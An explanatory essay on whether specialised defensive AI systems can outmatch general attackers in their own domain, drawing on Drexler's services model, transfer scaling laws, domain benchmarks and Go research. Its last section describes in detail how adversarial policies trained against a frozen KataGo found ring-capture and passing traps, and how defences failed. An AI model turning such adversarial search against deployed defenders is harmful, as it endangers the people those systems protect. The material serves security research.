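# Whether specialised defensive AI can beat a general attacker within its own domain

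## Why might specialised AI defenders be expected to win on their own ground?

Defensive AI is software that uses machine learning to protect people, money or systems from attackers. Most of it works within a single domain. Banks use models to check card payments for signs of fraud, companies use them to detect intruders in network traffic, and makers of synthetic DNA use screening software to compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. A *specialist defender* is an AI system built or adapted to protect one such domain, whatever its underlying model. Its *home ground* is that domain and the particular networks, accounts or laboratories it protects.

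A *general attacker* is an adversary with broad ability across many domains. It may be an autonomous AI agent, meaning a program that plans and acts on a computer without a person directing each step, or a group of people using a general-purpose model. If specialists reliably beat such attackers within their own domains, a society could live with dangerous agents by using a good specialist to defend each thing worth protecting. If they do not, defenders will need systems about as broad as the attackers' own, with whatever risks those systems bring.

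No defence stops every attack, so suppose the people concerned agree to tolerate $s$ successful attacks a year in the defender's domain. If an attacker makes $n$ attempts there in a year and each succeeds with probability $p$, the defender *outmatches* the attacker when the expected number of successes, $np$, is at most $s$ and the defence stays within its yearly budget. A card company may tolerate thousands of small frauds, while for orders of pandemic pathogens $s$ should be a small fraction of one. A defender can therefore lose because its defence is too expensive, even if it keeps $np$ below $s$. A better model that halves $p$ also gains nothing if automation lets the attacker double $n$.

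### Drexler's case for defensive services

Much of the thinking behind this hope goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals and proposed treating it as a growing collection of services. In a talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) described a service as something that people want done "in bounded time with bounded resources". His standard example was machine translation. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but it only takes in one string of text and puts out another.

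Developers build such services in one process and deploy them in another. Drexler drew several practical advantages from this separation, and two of them bear on defence. A stable product with one purpose lends itself to long testing before release. Its developers can also pool experience from every deployed copy, as makers of self-driving cars do when they train on millions of miles of driving a day. (He had further claims about how learning and specialisation relate, which belong with the question of depth.)

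Drexler accepted that an economy able to supply any AI service could also, unless somebody restrained it, supply the service of building a superintelligent agent. But he argued that such an agent would arrive in a world that already had security services at a comparable level. In a range of contests between attack and defence, he wrote, people could give the security systems arbitrarily large advantages in resources for analysis, planning, intelligence-gathering, field equipment, and action to prevent or respond to threats.

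Drexler was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* listed six "cognitive superpowers" that might let an AI take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom defined these in relative terms. An agent has the hacking superpower only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined, so "at most one agent can possess a particular superpower at any given time". Drexler distinguished superpowers from what he called *supercapabilities*, abilities that are enormous by present standards but that others may have too. He argued that superintelligence brings supercapabilities as a matter of course but brings superpowers only where everyone else has fallen far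 behind, and so "in a prepared world, mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers".

The distinction is sound, but it settles less about a single domain than it may seem to. Bostrom's threshold is for dominating the world, and an attacker needs far less capability to empty a bank account or break into a hospital's network. The hospital also has to rely on the defences it actually has, not on the combined capability of civilisation. On hacking, Drexler added that practical operating systems can already have mathematically provable security guarantees, and pointed to the seL4 kernel. That is an advantage for defenders who can use such systems, but a proof covers only specific properties of specific code, and most organisations run a lot of other software.

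A comment in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* suggests a different kind of defence. Another participant had worried that an AI could trade well enough to gather a large share of the world's wealth. The commenter replied that before this happened, governments would close electronic markets and make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper. The remark is offhand, but it points to the power to change the rules, which defenders often have on their own ground and attackers lack. It also shows why the definition of winning needs its clause about cost, since shutting down electronic trading would do serious economic harm.

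Drexler gave the defensive programme itself in a short chapter on whether hostile superintelligent agents need threaten world stability. It has four parts.

- Before any threat arrives, AI systems play out a design contest in which a red team invents attacks and a blue team invents defences. The simulations favour the red team in the quality of its hypothetical weapons and give the blue team a very large advantage in quantity. To be thorough, the contest would have to cover, at least as designs, nearly everything that technology could ever make possible.
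- The defenders then deploy what survived the contest, with more computing power and equipment than they expect to need.
- Surveillance sets a reliable upper limit on the physical means that untrusted parties could have acquired.
- Security measures, sized to that limit with a margin, block the threats. Drexler expected that better design would allow milder measures.

Drexler argues that a prepared and richly supplied defence can hold, and the services model explains why people might have one ready in time. This argument depends little on specialisation. Every step of his programme would still work if the defenders ran the same general model as the attacker, with no specialised training, but started years earlier and had a hundred times the computers. Most of the argument would fail if specialisation were their only advantage. His report does not answer whether a specialist beats a generalist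 with similar resources.

The preparation also has to be unopposed, as Drexler's heading for that step states, but fraudsters and hackers are already at work while banks and security firms prepare. The surveillance he describes looks for physical means such as weapons and factories, and a copied model running on rented computers is probably much harder to spot. The balance that denies anyone a superpower also depends on symmetry. It would fail if one country found a far cheaper way to run neural networks, kept it secret, and used it to pull ahead of everyone else's AI services. Drexler called the chapter "only an abstract sketch", and it contains no measurements.

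Drexler has since restated the idea in more political terms. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which synthesises a later series of his essays, envisages rapid, coordinated deployment of defensive systems "at scales that make offense pointless", with verification so that rivals can check that the systems are defensive. He expects AI to write much software together with proofs that it is correct, and holds that safety tools can be as capable as the systems they secure. His argument again rests on scale and capability. He presents the essays as conditional analysis that assumes a good outcome and works back to its requirements, so they are better evidence of what a successful defence needs than of how likely it is.

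### What language models changed

Drexler's 2019 report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. When he reviewed the report after GPT-4's release, he thought its abstract model still fitted, but he revised his account of specialisation. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, language models were a general technology that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted them to particular jobs through further training or instructions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He also conceded that general agents might be more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services reduced their value. He expected the main threat to come from humans with bad aims or too little care. His review did not revisit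 the chapters on security, so the defensive argument still rests on his earlier account of specialisation.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after the report (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"), explains the change by the cost of training. Training a separate model from scratch for every task made sense when training was cheap, but it makes little sense when adequate performance takes $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. In the critique's made-up example, automating any one task from scratch costs \$1 trillion, while a general model costs \$999 billion and each adaptation of it another \$1 billion. The two routes cost the same for one task, but for a hundred tasks the first costs \$100 trillion and the second about \$1.1 trillion.

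According to the critique, people would still specialise to reduce running costs. Once a general model does a job well, its owner will want to compress it until it does that job acceptably and little else, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. A translation model can probably be compressed a good deal, and a model doing a chief executive's work hardly at all. How far a model defending a network or a payment system can be compressed is an open question. It matters because a compressed defender may have lost the breadth it would need against an unusual attack.

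According to the same critique, most important AI systems will be built from a few base models and may inherit their faults. A specialised defender and its attacker may therefore share a base model. The defender could inherit a flaw from that model, and an attacker with a copy of the model could take its time looking for the flaw.

### Four kinds of specialist

Systems called "specialist" vary widely in their general ability, so a result about one kind may not hold for another.

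A narrow model trained from scratch learns only its own task. A famous example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, which Drexler cited as superintelligent within the narrow domain of Go. Many fraud detectors are also narrow, taking in a row of figures about a payment and producing a score. They cannot read an email or explain a decision, but they are fast and cost almost nothing to run.

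Developers can train a small language model on text from one field, such as reports of software flaws or logs of computer activity. An organisation can usually run this kind of model on its own machines, but it has less general knowledge than a general model to fall back on when a case is unlike anything in its training.

A fine-tuned frontier model starts out general and is then specialised. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and *fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on examples or tasks from one domain. The fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's breadth, and also its running costs unless somebody compresses it.

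The last kind involves no special training. Developers put a general model in a specialised *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, divides its work and checks its results. For network defence, the harness might let the model search logs, run suspicious files in isolation and pass its findings to a second copy for review. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, another of Drexler's later essays, describes systems in which some models direct others with narrower jobs, to the point that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

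Models trained from scratch and small language models are the most direct test of the hope that narrow systems can hold off broad ones. If only fine-tuned frontier models and harnessed general models win, then specialisation helps only as an addition to general ability, and a defender first needs access to a strong general model.

### Why a fair comparison is hard

Attack and defence are different enough tasks that a model's score on one is weak evidence of its ability at the other. An attacker may need only one way into a network, but the defender has to find the weak points, fix them without breaking anything customers depend on, and detect any intruder who still gets in. Some skills serve both sides, such as finding flaws in a program. After finding a flaw, the attacker writes an *exploit* (working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control), while the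 defender writes a patch and gets people to install it.

The two sides tend to differ in computing power, access and time as well as in breadth. A specialist might have a company's full source code and a month to study it, while a general agent sees only the public website and has an hour. If the specialist keeps the attacker out, its specialised training may not be the reason. A clean test would give both sides the same computing budget, access and time, and vary only how specialised the defender is. Such a test could measure the effect of specialisation but still mislead about who would win in practice, because it would remove advantages that real defenders have. Drexler's design contest has the opposite problem, because it deliberately gives the defence a huge advantage in resources, so a defensive win would reveal almost nothing about specialisation.

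### Measuring a detector

Many specialist defenders are detectors, which sort cases into suspicious and harmless. Three figures describe how well they do it.

*Recall* is the share of real attacks or flaws that the detector finds. If a company receives 50 fraudulent emails and its filter catches 45, recall is 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags. If a bank blocks 100 of 10,000 honest payments, its false-positive rate is 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real. If a scanner reports 40 flaws in a program and engineers confirm 10, precision is 25%, and most of the engineers' effort was wasted. Precision also falls as real attacks become rarer, even if the detector has not changed.

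These figures trade off against each other. A bank that lowers the score at which it blocks a payment will catch more fraud but also block more honest customers. Under the definition of winning, missed attacks raise $p$ and false alarms raise the cost of the defence.

High recall alone does not mean that $p$ is low enough. If an attacker sends ten different fraudulent emails to the filter with 90% recall, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. That chance would be lower for ten near-copies of one email, since the filter would probably treat them all alike, and higher if the attacker could see which emails the filter stopped and rewrite the next one accordingly.

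## Does specialised training give depth that general models lack?

A bank that wants to catch stolen cards can train a model only on card payments, or it can start from a model someone else has trained on a large part of the internet. Serious theories support both approaches, and each has clearly outperformed the other in some fields.

### Why narrow training might go deeper

Every learning system starts with assumptions about its problem, called its *inductive bias*. A convolutional network, the classic design for recognising images, applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same in any corner. The designer of a narrow system can choose assumptions that fit one problem closely. The system then needs fewer examples, because it does not have to learn what its designer already knew. For instance, the designer of a fraud detector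 can build it to compare each payment with the same customer's earlier ones.

A narrow system also uses all of its capacity for one job. A model has a fixed number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the ones that hold French grammar do little to help it spot a forged login. Drexler reported that Google trained a single translation model on twelve language pairs, with the same 278 million parameters it had used for one pair, and the results came "reasonably close" to those of the best single-pair models. Sharing the capacity made the translations somewhat worse, but far less so than dividing it by twelve would suggest.

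Private data may matter more. General language models learn mostly from text and images that are public or for sale. Card transactions, traffic inside a company's network and readings from laboratory instruments are mostly private, and many are not text. An organisation that holds such records can train a model on examples that no maker of a general model has seen.

Drexler also argued from the division of labour. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations hardly depend on one another, so different people can learn them in parallel, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. He expected the same of machines, with diminishing returns from extending one system to all human knowledge. As evidence, he cited a *mixture of experts*, a translation network containing thousands of small sub-networks. A managing component picked several sub-networks to process each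 fragment of a sentence. During training, the sub-networks came to specialise in different points of syntax and meaning, although nobody had assigned these specialities.

That example is better evidence for specialisation inside a model than for separate specialised models. Developers have since built many large general models as mixtures of experts, so a general attacker may already have this benefit. Drexler also argued that the best boundaries between fields of training would be soft. For example, he thought a module for translating chemistry textbooks should draw on models trained on mathematics.

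### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

People sometimes defend specialisation by citing the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. In the version given in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), all search or optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective function (the score the algorithm tries to raise).

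A similar result holds for learning from examples. Suppose a detector has seen a thousand network connections labelled harmless or malicious, and must now label a new one. If every possible way of labelling connections is equally likely, then each labelling that fits the thousand examples and marks the new connection malicious is matched by one that differs only in marking it harmless, so any detector will be right half the time on average.

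The result depends heavily on treating problems as equally likely. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all algorithms tie on a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which inputs get which scores in any of the problems always produces a problem that is also in the set. Shuffling destroys patterns, such as the tendency of two similar emails to be both fraudulent or both honest. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that the tie disappears except in a few extreme cases.

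Real data contain a lot of patterns. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) measures this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given dataset. Real datasets compress very well, whereas almost no data drawn at random, as the theorem assumes, can be compressed much. Neural networks also favour simple patterns, and this preference helps even convolutional networks, which were designed for images, on tables of numbers.

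The theorems therefore rule out a learner that does well on every conceivable problem, but not a general learner that does best, or nearly best, on all the problems that people in security, banking and biology will actually meet. They also do not guarantee that a specialist's assumptions are good. A fraud detector built on the assumption that next year's criminals will behave like last year's may do worse than one built on weaker assumptions.

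### The case for breadth

The main argument for general training is *transfer*, meaning improvement in one domain that comes from training in others. A model trained on a lot of ordinary code and technical manuals has already learned much of what it needs to interpret a malicious script. Transfer helps most where examples are scarce, as they are for any new kind of attack.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo disagreed with Drexler, arguing that people reuse most of the same mental faculties across tasks, and that if AI services also need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to unify them in one system, ideally one that could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. He also doubted that hard tasks divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how several services would share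 that work. Defending a network can also require an overall impression. An odd login, a strange email to the accounts department and a new program on a server may each look harmless to three separate detectors, but would be alarming together.

Ngo still found it plausible that narrow services would replace people in most difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system arrived, because deep learning might keep succeeding wherever training data were plentiful. He disagreed with Drexler most about tasks that need general reasoning.

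Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems able to act will outdo systems that only answer questions, even at answering questions, partly because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a detector must find the size above which a payment is suspicious, and can ask an investigator to label examples. With randomly chosen payments, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. If it always asks about a payment halfway between the largest known harmless one and the smallest known suspicious one, it needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 1%, that is roughly seven labels instead of a hundred. An attacker would also look for gaps in a defensive model's understanding. The essay warns that these gaps can be large when a model is trained on records of routine use, because experts avoid the worst mistakes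 and so leave no examples of them.

But Gwern contrasts tools with agents, and a narrow system can be an agent. One of his examples is AlphaGo, which plays only Go. It first learned to predict human moves, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. The essay gives defenders a good reason to experiment, for instance by attacking copies of their own networks, but it does not show that they need a general model.

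### A measurement of transfer

How much is general training worth to a specialist? Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried to express the answer as a quantity of data. They trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models learned from Python alone. Others first learned from English text, or from an equal mixture of text and other programming languages, before the researchers fine-tuned them on Python. For each pretrained model, the researchers then worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size, trained on nothing else, would have needed to predict equally well. They called this the *effective data transferred*, $D_T$, and found that it followed a simple formula:

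$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode words and their positions. The constants depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | $1.9\times10^4$ | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half other programming languages | $2.1\times10^5$ | 0.096 | 0.38 |

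Take a model with 100 million parameters and 10 million characters of Python. After pretraining on English,

$$D_T = 1.9\times10^4 \times (10^7)^{0.18} \times (10^8)^{0.38} \approx 3.8\times10^8.$$

General training had the same effect as about 380 million extra characters of Python ($D_T$), so the model performs as if it had nearly 39 times its actual amount of domain data. Pretraining on the mixture raises $D_T$ to about 1.1 billion characters, since other programming languages are closer to Python than English is.

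The advantage of pretraining shrinks as domain data grow. If the developer collects ten times as much Python, the multiplier after English pretraining falls from 39 to below 7. The advantage grows with model size. Because $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$ for English pretraining, using a model ten times larger increases the transferred data about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python. A defender with few examples therefore gains a lot by starting from a large general model.

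The smallest models gave the opposite result when data was plentiful. With one million parameters and more than about 100 million characters of Python, models trained from scratch did better than pretrained ones. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues called this *ossification*, as if pretraining had hardened the model's parameters against change. They thought that better tuning might fix it and that large models might behave differently, but tested neither idea. They also took it as support for the intuition that anyone with unlimited domain data should train on that data alone. A bank with billions of labelled payments and a small, fast model is fairly close to that position.

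This early result is narrow. Python was the only target, the score was the accuracy of predicted text rather than success at a task, and the formula fits only when domain data are scarce, so its constants can't be assumed to hold for network logs. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later added a term for the *transfer gap*, roughly the most that any amount of pretraining could contribute to a target domain. The gap varied considerably between datasets. Where general training transfers poorly, collecting good domain data is more cost-effective than further pretraining.

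### Where narrow systems led

Chess is the clearest win for specialists. Stockfish, a free chess program, searches millions of positions a second and scores them with a small neural network that its developers trained on billions of positions. Computer rating lists put it above 3,500 points, while the highest human rating ever recorded is 2,882. In August 2025 the data-science platform Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models. OpenAI's o3 won, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated its strength at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. These ratings come from different pools of players, but taken at face value, even a 2,000-point gap means the weaker side would be expected to score about one point in 100,000 games. General models have improved quickly since then, so Carlsen's estimate may understate their present strength.

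The engine's advantage does not come mainly from a chess-specific architecture, because a general design can play very well when trained on a very large amount of accurate chess data. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a 270-million-parameter transformer, the design behind language models, trained on ten million games in which Stockfish had scored the moves. The model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people without searching ahead.

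Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence was a harder test, because the rules are physical and no fast simulator gives the answer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the field's blind contest in 2020 with a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100. Its designers built a good deal of knowledge into the program. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species, since parts that mutate together often touch, and it checks that the distances among any three parts are geometrically consistent. It learned from a public archive of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

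Narrow systems still led in 2024, when most of the strongest entries in the same contest built on AlphaFold. But the built-in knowledge now seems less essential. In 2025 researchers at Apple published SimpleFold, which replaces the special geometric components with ordinary transformer layers. It gets competitive results after training on about nine million structures, most of them predicted by earlier programs. The geometric assumptions therefore seem to have partly made up for a shortage of data. SimpleFold is still a narrow system, however, and general language models have mostly approached the problem by running such programs.

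### Where general models caught up

In finance the outcome was different. *BloombergGPT* (Wu et al., 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial-data company Bloomberg trained on a roughly equal mixture of financial and general text. It beat open general models of comparable size on financial tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) compared the two on a test that asks a series of questions about figures in company reports, and found that GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. The comparison was hardly fair, since GPT-4 almost certainly took far more computing power to train, but it still matters to a defender because an attacker can rent the general model for very little.

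Specialised financial models have since become more competitive with general ones. Fin-R1, a model of only 7 billion parameters released in 2025, beat the much larger general model DeepSeek-R1 on two tests of financial calculation but scored slightly lower on average. Some of Fin-R1's skill came from a general model, however, because its developers trained it partly on answers written by DeepSeek-R1.

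Medicine offers a cleaner comparison. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori et al., 2023) got 90.2% from GPT-4 with no medical fine-tuning, by showing it similar solved questions and combining several attempts at each answer. These scores still come from different base models. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) removed this difference by testing medical models against the models they were built from. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models did better in about 12% of comparisons, tied in 50% and did worse in 38%.

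Medical fine-tuning often produced no measurable gain on these exams, and sometimes did harm. It can still make a small model good enough to use. Google said in 2025 that its 27-billion-parameter MedGemma model came within three points of DeepSeek-R1 on the licensing questions, at about a tenth of the running cost.

### What separates the two groups

| Field | Can an exact score guide training? | Are the key data outside ordinary text? | Are the rules fixed? |
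|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, from the result of each game | Mostly | Yes |
| Protein structure | Yes, from laboratory measurements | Yes | Yes, the laws of physics |
| Financial text | Only for some questions | No | No |
| Medical questions | Yes, for exams, but less so for patients | Mostly no | No |

When results can be scored exactly, a narrow system can practise far beyond what people have written down. A chess program can play itself all night, and the rules determine the result of each game. Nobody can produce new, correct interpretations of company reports at that rate. Exam questions also have exact answers, but specialist systems did not stay ahead on them, so exact scoring is not enough without a large supply of new problems to practise on.

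The kind of data probably matters as much. Financial news and medical textbooks are ordinary prose, which general models have already read a great deal of, so further training on them repeats much of what the model knows. Aligned protein sequences and three-dimensional coordinates are rare in general training data. Fixed rules also help, because past examples stay useful and nothing outside the domain changes the answer, whereas the answer to a question about a company's debts may depend on a war, a court case or the weather.

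Four cases are few, and the two where specialists led share all three features, so we cannot tell which feature matters most. The cases still suggest what to expect of defensive models. Card fraud detection has unusual, private data, but it may take weeks to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and criminals change their methods. Some software flaws have a nearly exact test, since a program either crashes on a given input or does not. Fraudulent emails are written in ordinary language, which a general model should handle well. Security language models trained on published reports are more like the medical models than like Stockfish.

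### Borrowed tools

Even where narrow systems are far ahead, a general agent may not need to match them if it can run them as tools. For example, an agent that plays chess badly can download Stockfish and copy its moves.

Gwern's essay contains the logic of this objection. He argued that an agent can do whatever a tool does by declining to act, so it should never do worse, provided it has learned when acting does not help. The same reasoning applies to an agent that borrows a tool. If the agent alone succeeds at some kind of task with probability $g$, and the tool with probability $t$, an agent that always relies on the better of the two succeeds with probability $\max(g,t)$. Drexler's own design is similar. He pictured general ability as a system that matches each task to a suitable narrow service and commissions a new service where none exists. Attackers could build such a system too. Ngo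 raised a similar worry, that an overseer trained to combine many bounded modules could use them for its own goals.

Knowing when to rely on the tool is itself a skill. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of engines. Gwern recounts that human partners once added a lot by choosing among the engines' suggestions, but that from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a mouse slip, increasingly decided games. An attacker that overrules a better tool will likewise lose some of the tool's advantage. This helps defenders only a little, since an agent can learn not to overrule the tool.

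The better reply is that owners can withhold tools. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it kept the code private and let outsiders use the program only through a website, with a daily limit and a restricted choice of molecules. But by the end of the year, DeepMind had released the code and other groups had published programs of similar accuracy. Those groups could do so largely because the laboratory-determined structures needed for training were public.

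Private data should remain a barrier for longer than private code. Even with a published description of a bank's fraud detector, nobody could rebuild it without comparable payment records. Computing power can also be a barrier if the tool is expensive to run, though a well-funded attacker can rent what it needs. If the bank keeps the detector secret, attackers also have no copy to search for flaws. They have to steal one or send real payments through the detector to learn how it behaves, and both cost money and leave a record.

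## Can a superhuman narrow system lose to a weaker opponent?

An attacker who does have a copy of a specialist can practise against it for as long as the computing budget lasts. The cleanest test of how much that practice helps comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best Go programs are much stronger than any human and, like chess engines, play only one game. The rules never change and nothing outside the board affects the result, so a specialist should be about as safe in Go as it can be anywhere.

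### How a weak program beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo learned from tens of millions of games against itself, a method called *self-play*. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead along the promising lines. Programmers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

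The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary was a small network that started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. A random player has almost no chance against a strong one, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or one with more search.

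The first weakness found was in how KataGo decided when to pass. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary learned to make KataGo pass while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost every game.

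They ran the same training again, with the rule in place, and got a much more serious attack. The new adversary sets up a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it. KataGo's stones now form a ring, which the adversary surrounds from the outside and captures whole. For most of the game KataGo's network puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attack also worked on KataGo without the passing rule:

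| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but a good home computer needs over an hour per move to run ten million visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

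Training this adversary took about a million games and, by the researchers' estimate, 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo (10% by a later estimate). The adversary never became good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server. Another researcher, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied its games and learned to build the ring himself, without a computer's help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on that server, a version of KataGo run by somebody else. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

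### Average and worst-case performance

A rating measures how well a player does on average against the opponents it usually meets. *Worst-case performance* is how well it does against its hardest opponent or input. Suppose two programs face opponents who play normally in 99.9% of games and try the ring trap in the other 0.1%. The made-up figures give each program's chance of winning.

| | Normal play | Ring trap | Average | Worst case |
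|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 99% | 3% | 98.9% | 3% |
| Program B | 95% | 90% | 95.0% | 90% |

If program $i$ wins with probability $w_{ij}$ against line of play $j$, and opponents choose that line with frequency $q_j$, its average win rate is $\sum_j q_j w_{ij}$ and its worst-case win rate is $\min_j w_{ij}$. Suppose program A has a higher average than program B, but one line of play, a trap, beats A in 97% of games and B in only 10%. A developer who trains for the average will prefer A, even though an attacker who knows about the trap will play it every time.

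Ordinary training does little to correct A's weakness to the trap. Raising its win rate against the trap from 3% to 90% would add less than 0.09 percentage points to its average win rate, about as much as a 0.1-point improvement in normal play. Self-play can do even less, because both players are the same network, and a network that has never learned to set the trap never has to escape from it. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has far too many positions for KataGo to reach it.

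Ratings also depend on strength being roughly transitive, meaning that a player who beats strong players will beat weak ones. But KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. The rating gaps between chess engines and language models in the previous section are therefore good evidence about normal play, but they can't rule out a trick that a much weaker player could use.

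Measurements of defensive systems have the same problem. A detector's recall on last year's attacks is an average over last year's attackers. The chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds, as used in the definition of outmatching, depends on which attempts the attacker makes, and an attacker who can search for weak points will raise $p$ towards the defender's worst case.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

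KataGo's developers had not been trying to stop this kind of attack, so they might have been able to fix the problem once they knew about it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They judged each by training new attackers against the defended program, since a defence that stops only known attacks is little use against an opponent who can look for others.

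Since December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, had been starting a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training against the December 2023 version of KataGo produced a new ring attack that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training. By May 2024 the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the attacker that exploited the two-stone mistake won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics chip), and it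 beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games.

The researchers ran a more thorough defence themselves, alternately training KataGo against the current adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general strength. With a moderate amount of search, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on. After the last round, the researchers trained one more adversary in the series, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. They also trained attackers that had never met the intermediate versions of KataGo. These did very well when KataGo's search was shallow but badly when it was deep.

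The remaining defence was a different kind of network. KataGo and the other leading programs use convolutional networks, and Wu had suggested that their small local filters might work well for small groups but fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which lacks that local bias. With a lot of search, it played at about the level of the best humans. A ring attacker trained against it won 78% of games, and even the original adversary, which was not trained against it, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

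| Defended program | New attacker | Attacker's win rate, by KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Next adversary in the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
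| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The visits in the last row are those of the transformer program. That row is the weakest evidence of the six because the transformer's training run was short and the attacker's total includes all the work that had gone into the original adversary. The result still shows that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they could not rule out that a much deeper transformer would have learned to handle rings.

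Human players see the rings that beat the defended programs as the same trick, so an amateur who has learned to answer one (by capturing the small group inside) can answer practically all of them. KataGo learned to handle the shapes it had seen in training but stayed vulnerable to slightly different ones.

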